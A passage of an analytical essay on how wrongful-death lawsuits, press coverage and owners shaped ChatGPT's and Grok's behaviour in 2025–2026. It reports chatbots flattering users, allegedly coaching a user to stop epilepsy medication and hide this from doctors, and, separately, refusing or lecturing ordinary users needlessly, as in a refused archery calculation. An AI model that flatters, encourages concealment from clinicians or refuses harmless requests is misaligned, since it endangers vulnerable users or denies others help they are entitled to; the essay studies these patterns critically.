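The states rely mainly on claims of consumer deception. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). A state can bring such a claim without tying it to one death. Its case depends on the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it delivered, which the company could narrow by promising less or by making the model safer. Florida combines a deceptive-practices claim with common-law claims, and its Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable.

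States can also bring a common-law claim for public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as public health. States have used it against opioid companies. It appeals to governments because a court can order the defendant to help repair the damage to the whole community. Applying it to chatbots stretches the doctrine, which developed around problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads.

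### Agreeableness as the alleged defect

The Raines' complaint lists "heightened sycophancy" among the features that allegedly made GPT‑4o dangerous, along with its memory, its humanlike manner and its habit of prolonging conversations. The request to coordinate the cases repeats the list almost word for word. The lawyers plead agreeableness as a design feature, which makes OpenAI's tuning the subject of the case. Unlike a single terrible reply, which might be an accident, a tendency to agree comes from training, so the plaintiffs can ask how OpenAI weighted its reward signals, which versions it rejected and what its testers thought of them.

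Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew because it flattered users. To fix the problem, OpenAI went back to the late-March version, which was the one generally in use when he died. The rollback ended the public embarrassment, but if the Raines are right, it also restored a dangerous model.

The complaint also treats the loosening of refusals as a defect. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content that promoted or depicted self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, the first Model Spec said that the assistant should give people space to feel heard and "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. Edelson PC presents these changes as a decision to put engagement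 ahead of safety.

The documents the complaint quotes support a milder reading. The 2022 rule concerned content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, so it did not clearly forbid a reply to someone who said they felt suicidal. Both later versions required the assistant to offer crisis resources, and the 2025 version barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. A bare refusal can also be cruel to someone asking for help. Even the clinicians whose open letter the complaint cites wanted ChatGPT to direct people to a human being, not just refuse to answer. These points don't excuse the replies in Adam's transcript, which would also have broken OpenAI's written rules, but they suggest that the rules may matter less to the case than how poorly the model followed them.

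In another suit, the parents of a teenager who died of an overdose similarly say that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use and that GPT‑4o gave more direct guidance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*.

A company that relaxes a rule therefore takes a legal risk, because the stricter version proves that a more cautious design was possible. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic advertised fewer refusals as an improvement. If a newly permitted answer had hurt someone, a lawyer could have described the change as the removal of a safeguard. Tightening a rule carries much less of this risk.

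Bernard and Hendrix write that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. To support this claim, the states would need records of why OpenAI chose particular versions. They would want to confirm, for example, the employees' account of why HH won its A/B test.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI disputes both the facts and the law. In its answer to the Raines, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and bar anyone from using it for self-harm (filing quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*). The argument about referrals bears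 on causation and deserves weight. The misuse argument is less persuasive when a company knows that many teenagers use its product, although a jury could still assign part of the responsibility to the user.

Strict liability applies to products, so these lawsuits also raise the question of whether a chatbot is one. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to extend strict liability to ideas and information, such as the contents of a book. In Garcia, the judge let the product claims go ahead so far as they concerned the design of the app and not the ideas its characters expressed. The headline of one report, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), makes the decision sound more final than it was. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the question of whether the app was a product was still open when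 the case settled.

In suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI had told a federal court by October 2026 that ChatGPT was not a product and that chatbots were not liable for the criminal use of factual information, Field (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In Canadian shooting suits, the company also denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

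Section 230, a federal law of 1996, protects internet companies from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. OpenAI invoked it against the Raines. The law suits a social network, where users write the posts, better than it suits ChatGPT, which generates the disputed words itself. OpenAI could reply that those words derive from other people's writing in the training data. According to a second Mondaq analysis, that argument is hard to sustain when the model produces new text, and Altman appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230 at a Senate hearing in 2023.

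The First Amendment's protection of free speech is probably the stronger defence. The judge in Garcia rejected it at an early stage, but whether chatbot output counts as speech remains unsettled. A social media case offers some guidance. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, ruling that the harm came from the design of their platforms, not the content on them. Meta expects to win on appeal.

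The distinction between design and content will be harder to apply to sycophancy. A lawyer can describe a social network's endless feed without mentioning a single post, but can hardly show that a chatbot flatters people without quoting what it wrote. OpenAI can argue that the plaintiffs are suing over content, and the plaintiffs can answer that they are suing over the training that made such content likely. To support that answer, they need evidence about reward signals and testing as well as transcripts.

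### How a suit reaches the people who tune a model

Lawsuits most obviously affect the product through expected damages, the likely cost of losing multiplied by the chance of losing. If a company's lawyers think that answers about medication or suicide could cost it tens of millions of dollars, they have a reason to ask for stricter behaviour on those subjects. They may ask long before a trial, because the company can't wait for a verdict to decide how its next model should behave.

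Disclosure can hurt a company even if it eventually wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that defendants may win on legal doctrine and still have to hand over extensive records of design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. At OpenAI these could include the test results for HH and any Slack messages about its sycophancy. Because an ignored warning looks terrible in court, the prospect of disclosure gives managers a reason to take testers' warnings seriously, but it also gives employees a reason not to write warnings down.

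Published tests can become evidence as well. When OpenAI released GPT‑5, its safety report included new results for GPT‑4o. According to the complaint, GPT‑4o scored 100% at withholding self-harm instructions on a single-prompt test, but 73.5% on a test that used longer conversations. Edelson PC argues that the easier test had created an illusion of safety. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the harder test's results, and a more secretive company would have given the plaintiffs less evidence.

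Lawsuits can put pressure on AI labs through insurers and investors even if no plaintiff ever wins. An insurer can raise its premiums, refuse to cover chatbot claims or ask what safeguards are in place. Investors want to know how large the liabilities might become. Both will generally prefer a more predictable model, even if they have no opinion on how warm an assistant should be.

A court can also order changes directly. The Raines want ChatGPT to verify users' ages, end conversations automatically when anyone discusses methods of suicide, and refuse questions about such methods in a way that can't be circumvented. They also want an independent monitor to audit OpenAI every quarter. Refusing to explain methods to a teenager would have little effect on other users, but ending every conversation in which the subject comes up would also cut off a nurse, a crime novelist and a mother worried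 by messages on her son's phone. A judge could order a narrower version, or the parties could agree to one in a settlement. A settlement binds only the companies that sign it and sets no precedent.

### Later repairs as evidence

Companies that fix a product after an accident worry that a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault. California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would be unlikely to leave a defect in place, since that would lead to many more lawsuits.

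The Raines claim both negligence and strict liability. A jury could therefore consider the parental controls OpenAI introduced after their suit in deciding whether GPT‑4o was defective, but it could not use them to find OpenAI negligent. The federal rule also bars evidence of later repairs in product-defect claims, unless the plaintiff needs it for another purpose, such as showing that a disputed repair was feasible.

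Ault's reasoning applies fairly well to ChatGPT. With hundreds of millions of users, an unrepaired fault could cause harm again within days, and the company would have no good excuse. The reasoning applies less well to public explanations of faults. On the day the Raines sued in August, OpenAI published a post conceding that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In their complaint, the Raines call this an admission and say that OpenAI had not acknowledged the safety problems until then. The second claim goes too far, because on 2 May OpenAI had publicly described the flattering update as a possible risk to mental health. But a lawyer who saw how the Raines used the post might advise the company to repair its next model without explaining the fault publicly.

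### Whether liability makes assistants too cautious

A company that thinks only about lawsuits will make its chatbot refuse too much. A family can sue over an answer that contributed to a death, but someone who gets a useless warning instead of an answer can rarely sue, because the loss is small and hard to prove.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company is choosing between a broad rule and a narrow rule for questions about medication. Either rule would prevent one death a year, which would cost society $10 million, and one lawsuit, which would cost the company $5 million. The broad rule would needlessly refuse 40,000 people and the narrow rule 1,000. Each needless refusal costs the user $300 in time and worry, and costs the company $1 in lost business.

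| Annual effect | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| On society | $2 million loss | $9.7 million gain |
| On a company that families can sue | $4.96 million gain | $4.999 million gain |
| On a company that nobody can sue | $40,000 loss | $1,000 loss |

A company facing lawsuits would gain from either rule, even the one that does more harm than good. It would gain only $39,000 more from the narrow rule, and that may not cover the cost of developing it. A company that nobody can sue would adopt neither rule and so would not prevent the death.

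Medicine offers a partial test of the argument. Doctors practise defensively when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in American states with and without limits on malpractice claims. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered hospital spending by several per cent, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found something similar in military hospitals, where serving members of the armed forces could not sue.

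Liability thus seems to produce some caution that does patients no good, though the effect is moderate. It may be smaller for chatbots, because a doctor or hospital often earns money from an extra test, whereas an AI company that refuses too much annoys its customers. But these studies measured extra treatment, whereas a needless refusal is more like a surgeon turning away a risky patient. An AI company can also refuse millions of people at once by changing one model.

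Removing liability would create the opposite problem, because the other feedback channels can miss serious harm or even reward it. According to the complaint, Adam Raine's daily use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, and he had a paid subscription. Judged by usage figures alone, this would have looked like success. OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. His parents had to sue to make OpenAI bear some of the cost of that failure.

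The law partly counters excessive caution. One of California's two tests for a defective design weighs risks against benefits, so a company can defend a permissive rule by showing how many people a stricter one would have turned away. The company can only show this if it has counted needless refusals as carefully as harmful answers. The other test is based only on what an ordinary consumer would expect, so these figures would be less useful there.

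### A lawsuit over a model that had already gone

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose. ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, but then allegedly drew up a plan to stop the drug over about 25 days and told her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that on 9 February she told ChatGPT she had had a seizure, and it allegedly encouraged her to continue. She died on or about 12 February.

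OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT the next day, as planned. Her parents sued on 27 October, more than eight months later, so their suit can't have influenced the decision to withdraw the model. OpenAI responded that newer versions were better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which does not establish that ChatGPT caused it. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* described the case before any court had ruled on the allegations.

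The suit could still influence later models. Her parents' lawyers point out that the Model Spec firmly prohibits reproducing copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. They argue that advice on medication deserved the same hard limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A ban on all guidance about prescriptions would stop ChatGPT from planning a secret withdrawal from an epilepsy drug, but also from telling someone what the leaflet says about a missed dose. A narrower rule could require it to stop helping with a dose reduction that no doctor has approved and to treat a reported seizure as an emergency.

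Some suits have an effect sooner. OpenAI published its post about safeguards weakening on the day the Raines sued, and it soon made ChatGPT more cautious about mental health, when the court had done nothing except receive the complaint. The filing first had an effect as a news story, with a named child and pages of transcripts, and the legal pressure added to that.

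## ChatGPT becomes more cautious, then less: August 2025 to 2026

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Over the next six weeks, it made ChatGPT more careful with people in distress. In mid-October it promised to relax the restrictions, and in March 2026 it replaced a model that many users found preachy.

### New safeguards in the autumn of 2025

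In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help. The company conceded that in a long conversation, ChatGPT might first mention a suicide hotline but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. The classifiers that should have blocked such answers sometimes rated them as less serious than they were.

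The company was also preparing an update to GPT‑5 for users who were losing touch with reality. Its example was someone who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive 24 hours a day. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and ask curious questions, which could strengthen the belief. After the update, it would explain that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest.

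On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would switch to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. OpenAI said such models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. By late September, OpenAI was testing the system, and users of GPT‑4o had noticed and objected. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley explained that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

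OpenAI also wrote separate rules for teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published on 16 September, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT should engage in flirtatious conversation or help with a story that depicts a suicide if an adult asks, but should do neither for a teenager. If a teenager was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

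To apply these rules OpenAI needed to know who was a teenager, so it was building a system to estimate age from how people used ChatGPT. When in doubt, it would apply the teenage rules. OpenAI introduced its parental controls on 29 September, according to *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* by the youth-safety consultant Vaishnavi J (2025). Parents could link their account to their child's, switch off ChatGPT's memory and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress.

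### What the October update achieved

OpenAI released the promised update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. On 27 October the company published its results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It counted an answer as unwanted if the answer did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations.

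| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Fall in unwanted answers in everyday use | Fall compared with GPT‑4o, as judged by clinicians | Compliant answers in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

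ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one group. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the estimates considerably.

The clinicians saw less improvement than the everyday figures suggest. In August OpenAI said that GPT‑5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT‑4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor answers, the total fall since GPT‑4o would be about 74%, but for psychosis and mania the clinicians found a 39% fall. They were judging deliberately difficult conversations, which may explain much of the gap. They agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

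The everyday figures compare the update with the GPT‑5 version of 15 August, which OpenAI released around the time it was making the model warmer, so some of the improvement may have come from undoing the effects of that warmth.

OpenAI published no matching figure for how often ChatGPT treated people as if they were in crisis when they were not. It did acknowledge that catching most real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both accuracy figures are invented). Among a million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) show such signs, it would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 by mistake, about sixteen false alarms for each real case. A false alarm does little harm if ChatGPT just answers more carefully, but it is irritating if ChatGPT tells the person to breathe.

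### A promise to relax, and a target for daily users

Altman announced the relaxation on 14 October, eleven days after the update and nearly two weeks before OpenAI published the results. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes his statement that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He conceded that this had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues".

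ChatGPT would be allowed more personality within weeks, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it from December. The promise of erotica got most of the attention, and the next day Altman said it was "just one example" of more freedom for adults, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post*.

Altman's statement is unusually direct evidence of an overcorrection because he admitted the drawbacks of the restrictions while they were still in force. He said OpenAI had accepted those drawbacks deliberately because the problem was so serious. Microsoft had made a similar choice when it limited Bing conversations. Altman's claim that the danger had passed was less well supported, since on OpenAI's hardest automated tests the updated model still gave a non-compliant answer about one time in twelve when users showed signs of psychosis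 or mania.

OpenAI executives also feared that caution would drive users away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

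This is the clearest case in ChatGPT's history of a usage target conflicting with caution, because Turley reportedly blamed the safer model for the problem in his message and linked to the target. It doesn't prove that the target caused Altman's announcement. The two reporters do not say which day in October the message went out, and Altman insisted that ChatGPT would act like a friend only for people who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". Such alarms were also fairly common at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it had declared a "code red", the more serious alert, several times.

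In August OpenAI had written that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it did not measure success by time spent. A target for daily users does not strictly contradict that, since someone who asks one question a day counts as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours. But the easiest way to increase either daily users or time spent may be to make ChatGPT better company, and OpenAI had just spent two months trying to reduce users' emotional reliance on it.

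Altman declared another code red at the start of December, after Google released a strong competitor. His memo promised a faster, more personalised ChatGPT that could answer a wider range of questions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*.

### The adult mode

OpenAI postponed the erotic conversations from December to the first quarter of 2026, then shelved them in late March with no new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, gives several reasons.

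Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and found it hard to reverse this selectively. When they used training data with sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI's advisers worried about unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors thought the feature would earn too little to justify the risk to the company's reputation. In the same week, OpenAI listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

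Age checks were another obstacle. OpenAI had started rolling out its age-prediction system in January. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system takes into account a user's stated age, the age of the account, and when and how the person uses ChatGPT. It restricts suspected teenagers' access to graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and depictions of self-harm, among other things. An adult misclassified as a teenager can restore full access by sending a selfie to an outside verification company.

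In internal tests, the system was wrong about 10% of the time, according to The Next Web. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers and that the system misjudges a tenth of each group. It would place 90 teenagers under the stricter rules and miss ten, but it would also place 90 adults under those rules, so half the people subject to them would be adults. For erotica, the ten teenagers treated as adults would be the more serious problem.

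Adults therefore got the friendlier personality Altman had promised in October, but not the erotica he had also promised. OpenAI could adjust the tone again within weeks, whereas a single news story about a child in a sexual conversation with ChatGPT could have done lasting damage.

### Why GPT‑5.2 Instant annoyed people

OpenAI released GPT‑5.2 on 11 December and said it would have a warmer, more conversational tone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). Many users found it condescending instead. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes people on Reddit who felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. It kept telling them to take a breath or stop spiralling. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

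The autumn's safety work may explain this manner. OpenAI had published model answers in October, including a reply to someone who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT told the person "clearly and gently" that this was impossible, then asked them to name five things they could see and to breathe in for four seconds and out for six. That is a sensible way to talk to a terrified person, but it is insulting to someone asking about a tax form. The training for such cases could plausibly have spread to ordinary conversations, though OpenAI has not said that it did.

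OpenAI first tried a small correction, giving GPT‑5.2 Instant a more measured tone on 10 February 2026. Altman called the result "Not a huge change", as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports. On 3 March OpenAI replaced the model with GPT‑5.3 Instant, and in the announcement it acknowledged the needless refusals, the moralising introductions and the "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

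The announcement's archery example, a request for help with a very long shot, shows that more than the tone had changed. Both models gave the textbook formula for the range of a projectile without air resistance:

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

Here v is the arrow's speed, θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. GPT‑5.2 would not use the formula to help anyone hit a real target. GPT‑5.3 asked for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass, the distance and the wind, and offered to work out the launch angle. In its example, an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second and 45 degrees would fly about 845 metres in a vacuum, but air resistance limits real arrows to between 200 and 350 metres.

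OpenAI commented that GPT‑5.2 did eventually answer the question, after a long preamble about what it could not do. This understates the difference, because GPT‑5.3 offered a calculation that GPT‑5.2 had refused to make. The new answer seems right for a sport whose physics is in school textbooks, but it shows that OpenAI had changed what ChatGPT would help with, as well as cutting the preamble.

The dating example shows much less change. GPT‑5.3's reply no longer included "you're not broken", but it still opened by saying that such difficulties are not usually a sign of something wrong with the person. Later it added "You might not be the problem" and described the user as someone who wants authenticity and depth. It also mentioned that they were about to move to New York, a detail that may have come from earlier chats. OpenAI had removed the phrase that people mocked but left much of the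 reassurance, some of it flattering.

The announcement gives precise figures for accuracy, including a 26.8% fall in invented facts on high-stakes questions when the model could search the web. OpenAI also says refusals fell significantly, but it gives no figure and doesn't report whether GPT‑5.3 answered more requests that it should have declined. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI had corrected the caution or overcorrected it.

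### Later models, up to GPT‑6

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone. On 16 March Altman agreed with a user who called ChatGPT's humanity its most distinctive feature, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”*. At about the same time, OpenAI removed the teasing phrases at the end of GPT‑5.3 Instant's answers, such as a promise of something the user would never believe. Those phrases tended to prolong conversations, so removing them is some evidence that OpenAI was not simply maximising use. On 5 May OpenAI introduced a new default model with shorter answers and fewer follow-up questions, and promised in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) to keep the "warmth and personality" that people enjoyed.

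Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding safeguards for people in crisis. Two days after GPT‑5.5 Instant, its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that adults could nominate a friend or relative whom the company might alert if the user seemed to be in serious trouble. The same month, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. It checked whether the summaries made everyday conversations worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. Its October 2025 results had not included this kind of check.

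OpenAI removed the lecturing tone and some of the refusals, but it did not fully restore ChatGPT's August 2025 behaviour.

In September 2026, users still disagreed about how much ChatGPT flattered them. In another of TechRadar's informal tests, the writer claimed that AI-generated text is easy to spot and mentioned having worked as a technology journalist for 15 years. ChatGPT said this experience probably made the writer better than most people at spotting it, but still disputed the claim.

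The latest change again aimed to reduce flattery. On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT‑6 Luna, which ChatGPT's free users had received earlier that month, to give shorter answers with less excessive praise. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the average answer to a set of health questions became 12% shorter, but the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. It was still more accurate than the equivalent model from August.

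Its score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error (a measure of how much it could vary by chance) of about 0.97. If the old score was about as uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

OpenAI published no comparative results for flattery, so only the losses have been quantified. It is too early to call the update an overcorrection, because lower accuracy is not the opposite of flattery and may come from the shorter answers. Still, it is awkward for OpenAI that the model flatters less but does slightly worse with people in distress, because the company had treated these as related problems.

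Paying subscribers kept their usual model and got the new version only after using up their normal allowance. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* mentions Arizona's lawsuit as background, but the update came only fifteen days after the filing, which is a short time to retrain and test a model. Tom's Guide also reports that a new Model Spec dropped most of OpenAI's detailed style rules so that the tone could adapt to each user's preferences.

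### How much of the caution the lawsuits caused

The timing makes the Raine suit look decisive. OpenAI published its post on the day of the filing, released a plan seven days later and introduced parental controls within five weeks. In the August post, it said it had planned to wait until after its next major update to say more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so at once. The suit, or the reporting of it, therefore brought the announcement forward.

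However, much of the work had started earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 2024, including a month-long trial with 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. GPT‑5, which OpenAI had trained to push back more against delusions, came out nearly three weeks before the suit. The company also said it had begun work on tools for families earlier that year. When the Raines sued, OpenAI was already preparing the GPT‑5 update it released in October.

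The lawsuit can't have started the project, because GPT‑5's release and Heidecke's presentation both came before it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying that it was already at work when the family sued, but the release date is public and the account of the presentation comes from an independent investigation.

Outside pressure may well have led OpenAI to expand its safety work. In late August the company was working with more than 90 physicians on mental health, and by late October with more than 170 clinicians. On 26 August it promised parental controls "soon", and a week later it promised them within a month. Some of this expansion would probably have happened anyway, but the new deadline is hard to explain without outside pressure.

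The suit is harder to separate from the press coverage. Edwards (2025), in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, points out that OpenAI's post followed a New York Times report on the Raines' case. OpenAI would hardly have needed to respond publicly the same day if no newspaper had noticed the complaint. Regulators and politicians were also involved. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) mentions two weeks of expanded talks with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. The Federal Trade Commission was asking companies about companion chatbots, and Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

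The lawsuits probably affected how quickly and publicly OpenAI introduced the new safeguards more than whether it introduced them. They probably had the most influence on the protections for teenagers, because the first plaintiffs were a teenager's parents and politicians were also concerned about teenagers. They affected the adult mode more directly than the October update, since OpenAI was warning investors about the suits in the week it gave up the adult mode. None of the lawsuits asked for ChatGPT to tell users to calm down when they weren't upset.

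### Separate versions for teenagers and adults

When ChatGPT has one set of rules for everyone, rules strict enough to protect a 14-year-old in despair draw complaints from a novelist writing about one, and loosening them puts the teenager at risk. Separate versions for teenagers and adults should let OpenAI tighten the rules for the teenager and loosen them for the novelist.

OpenAI completed the separation on 18 August 2026 with a version for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT automatically gives this version to people who state an age in that range or whom the system estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. When a student seems to want a shortcut through their homework, it guides them through the steps instead.

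Separating adults from minors has not ended the swing between caution and permissiveness for adults. Most of the people in the seven suits of November 2025 were adults, and so was Bowen Wan. OpenAI can infer little from a user's age about whether they are ill, lonely or suicidal. The people who cancelled their subscriptions over GPT‑5.2's tone were presumably adults too, and their complaints continued after OpenAI began rolling out age prediction. OpenAI still has to decide how much to protect fragile adults when doing so makes ChatGPT worse for sturdier ones.

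The version for teenagers will probably move mostly toward more caution. Parents, politicians and courts press for it, and few people will campaign for a 16-year-old's right to write a short story about suicide, even if writing it would help them or their English teacher has asked for it. Teenagers can complain, but OpenAI has little reason to relax the rules for them when a mistake could bring another lawsuit. OpenAI now publishes tests of how its models handle self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content with under-18s. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any test of how often the teenage version refuses harmless requests.

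The two versions also affect each other through the age estimates. An adult who is mistakenly given the teenage version experiences its caution as over-refusal. *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that adults were complaining of this in early 2026. OpenAI could satisfy them by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as a teenager, but more teenagers would then get the adult rules.

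## Political pressure and an owner's instructions: Grok and the order on “woke AI”

An owner can order a company to change its assistant, while newspapers, customers and courts have to persuade it. Elon Musk spent much of 2025 complaining that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, was too left-wing, and xAI rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times. That July the US government also began using its power as a customer to oppose what it called "woke AI".

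### Musk's complaints and Grok's answers

Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social network, where users can bring it into public threads. In June 2025 a user objected that Grok had called right-wing violence in America more deadly than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

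The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper measured the effect of such changes. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had given it over time. Some answers changed completely. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk also disliked an answer and said he would "fix that by morning".

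| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Cannot say without neutral statistics (16 May prompt) | The left, by number of incidents (6 July prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | Potentially infinite (8 July) | Two, scientifically (11 July) |

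By 11 July the new prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). At most six or seven of the 41 answers can have stayed the same.

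Grok's June answer about violence concerned how deadly it was, and its July answer concerned the number of incidents. Both could in principle be true, but readers who see only one answer will get a very different impression depending on which one they see.

### The unauthorised edit and the antisemitic posts

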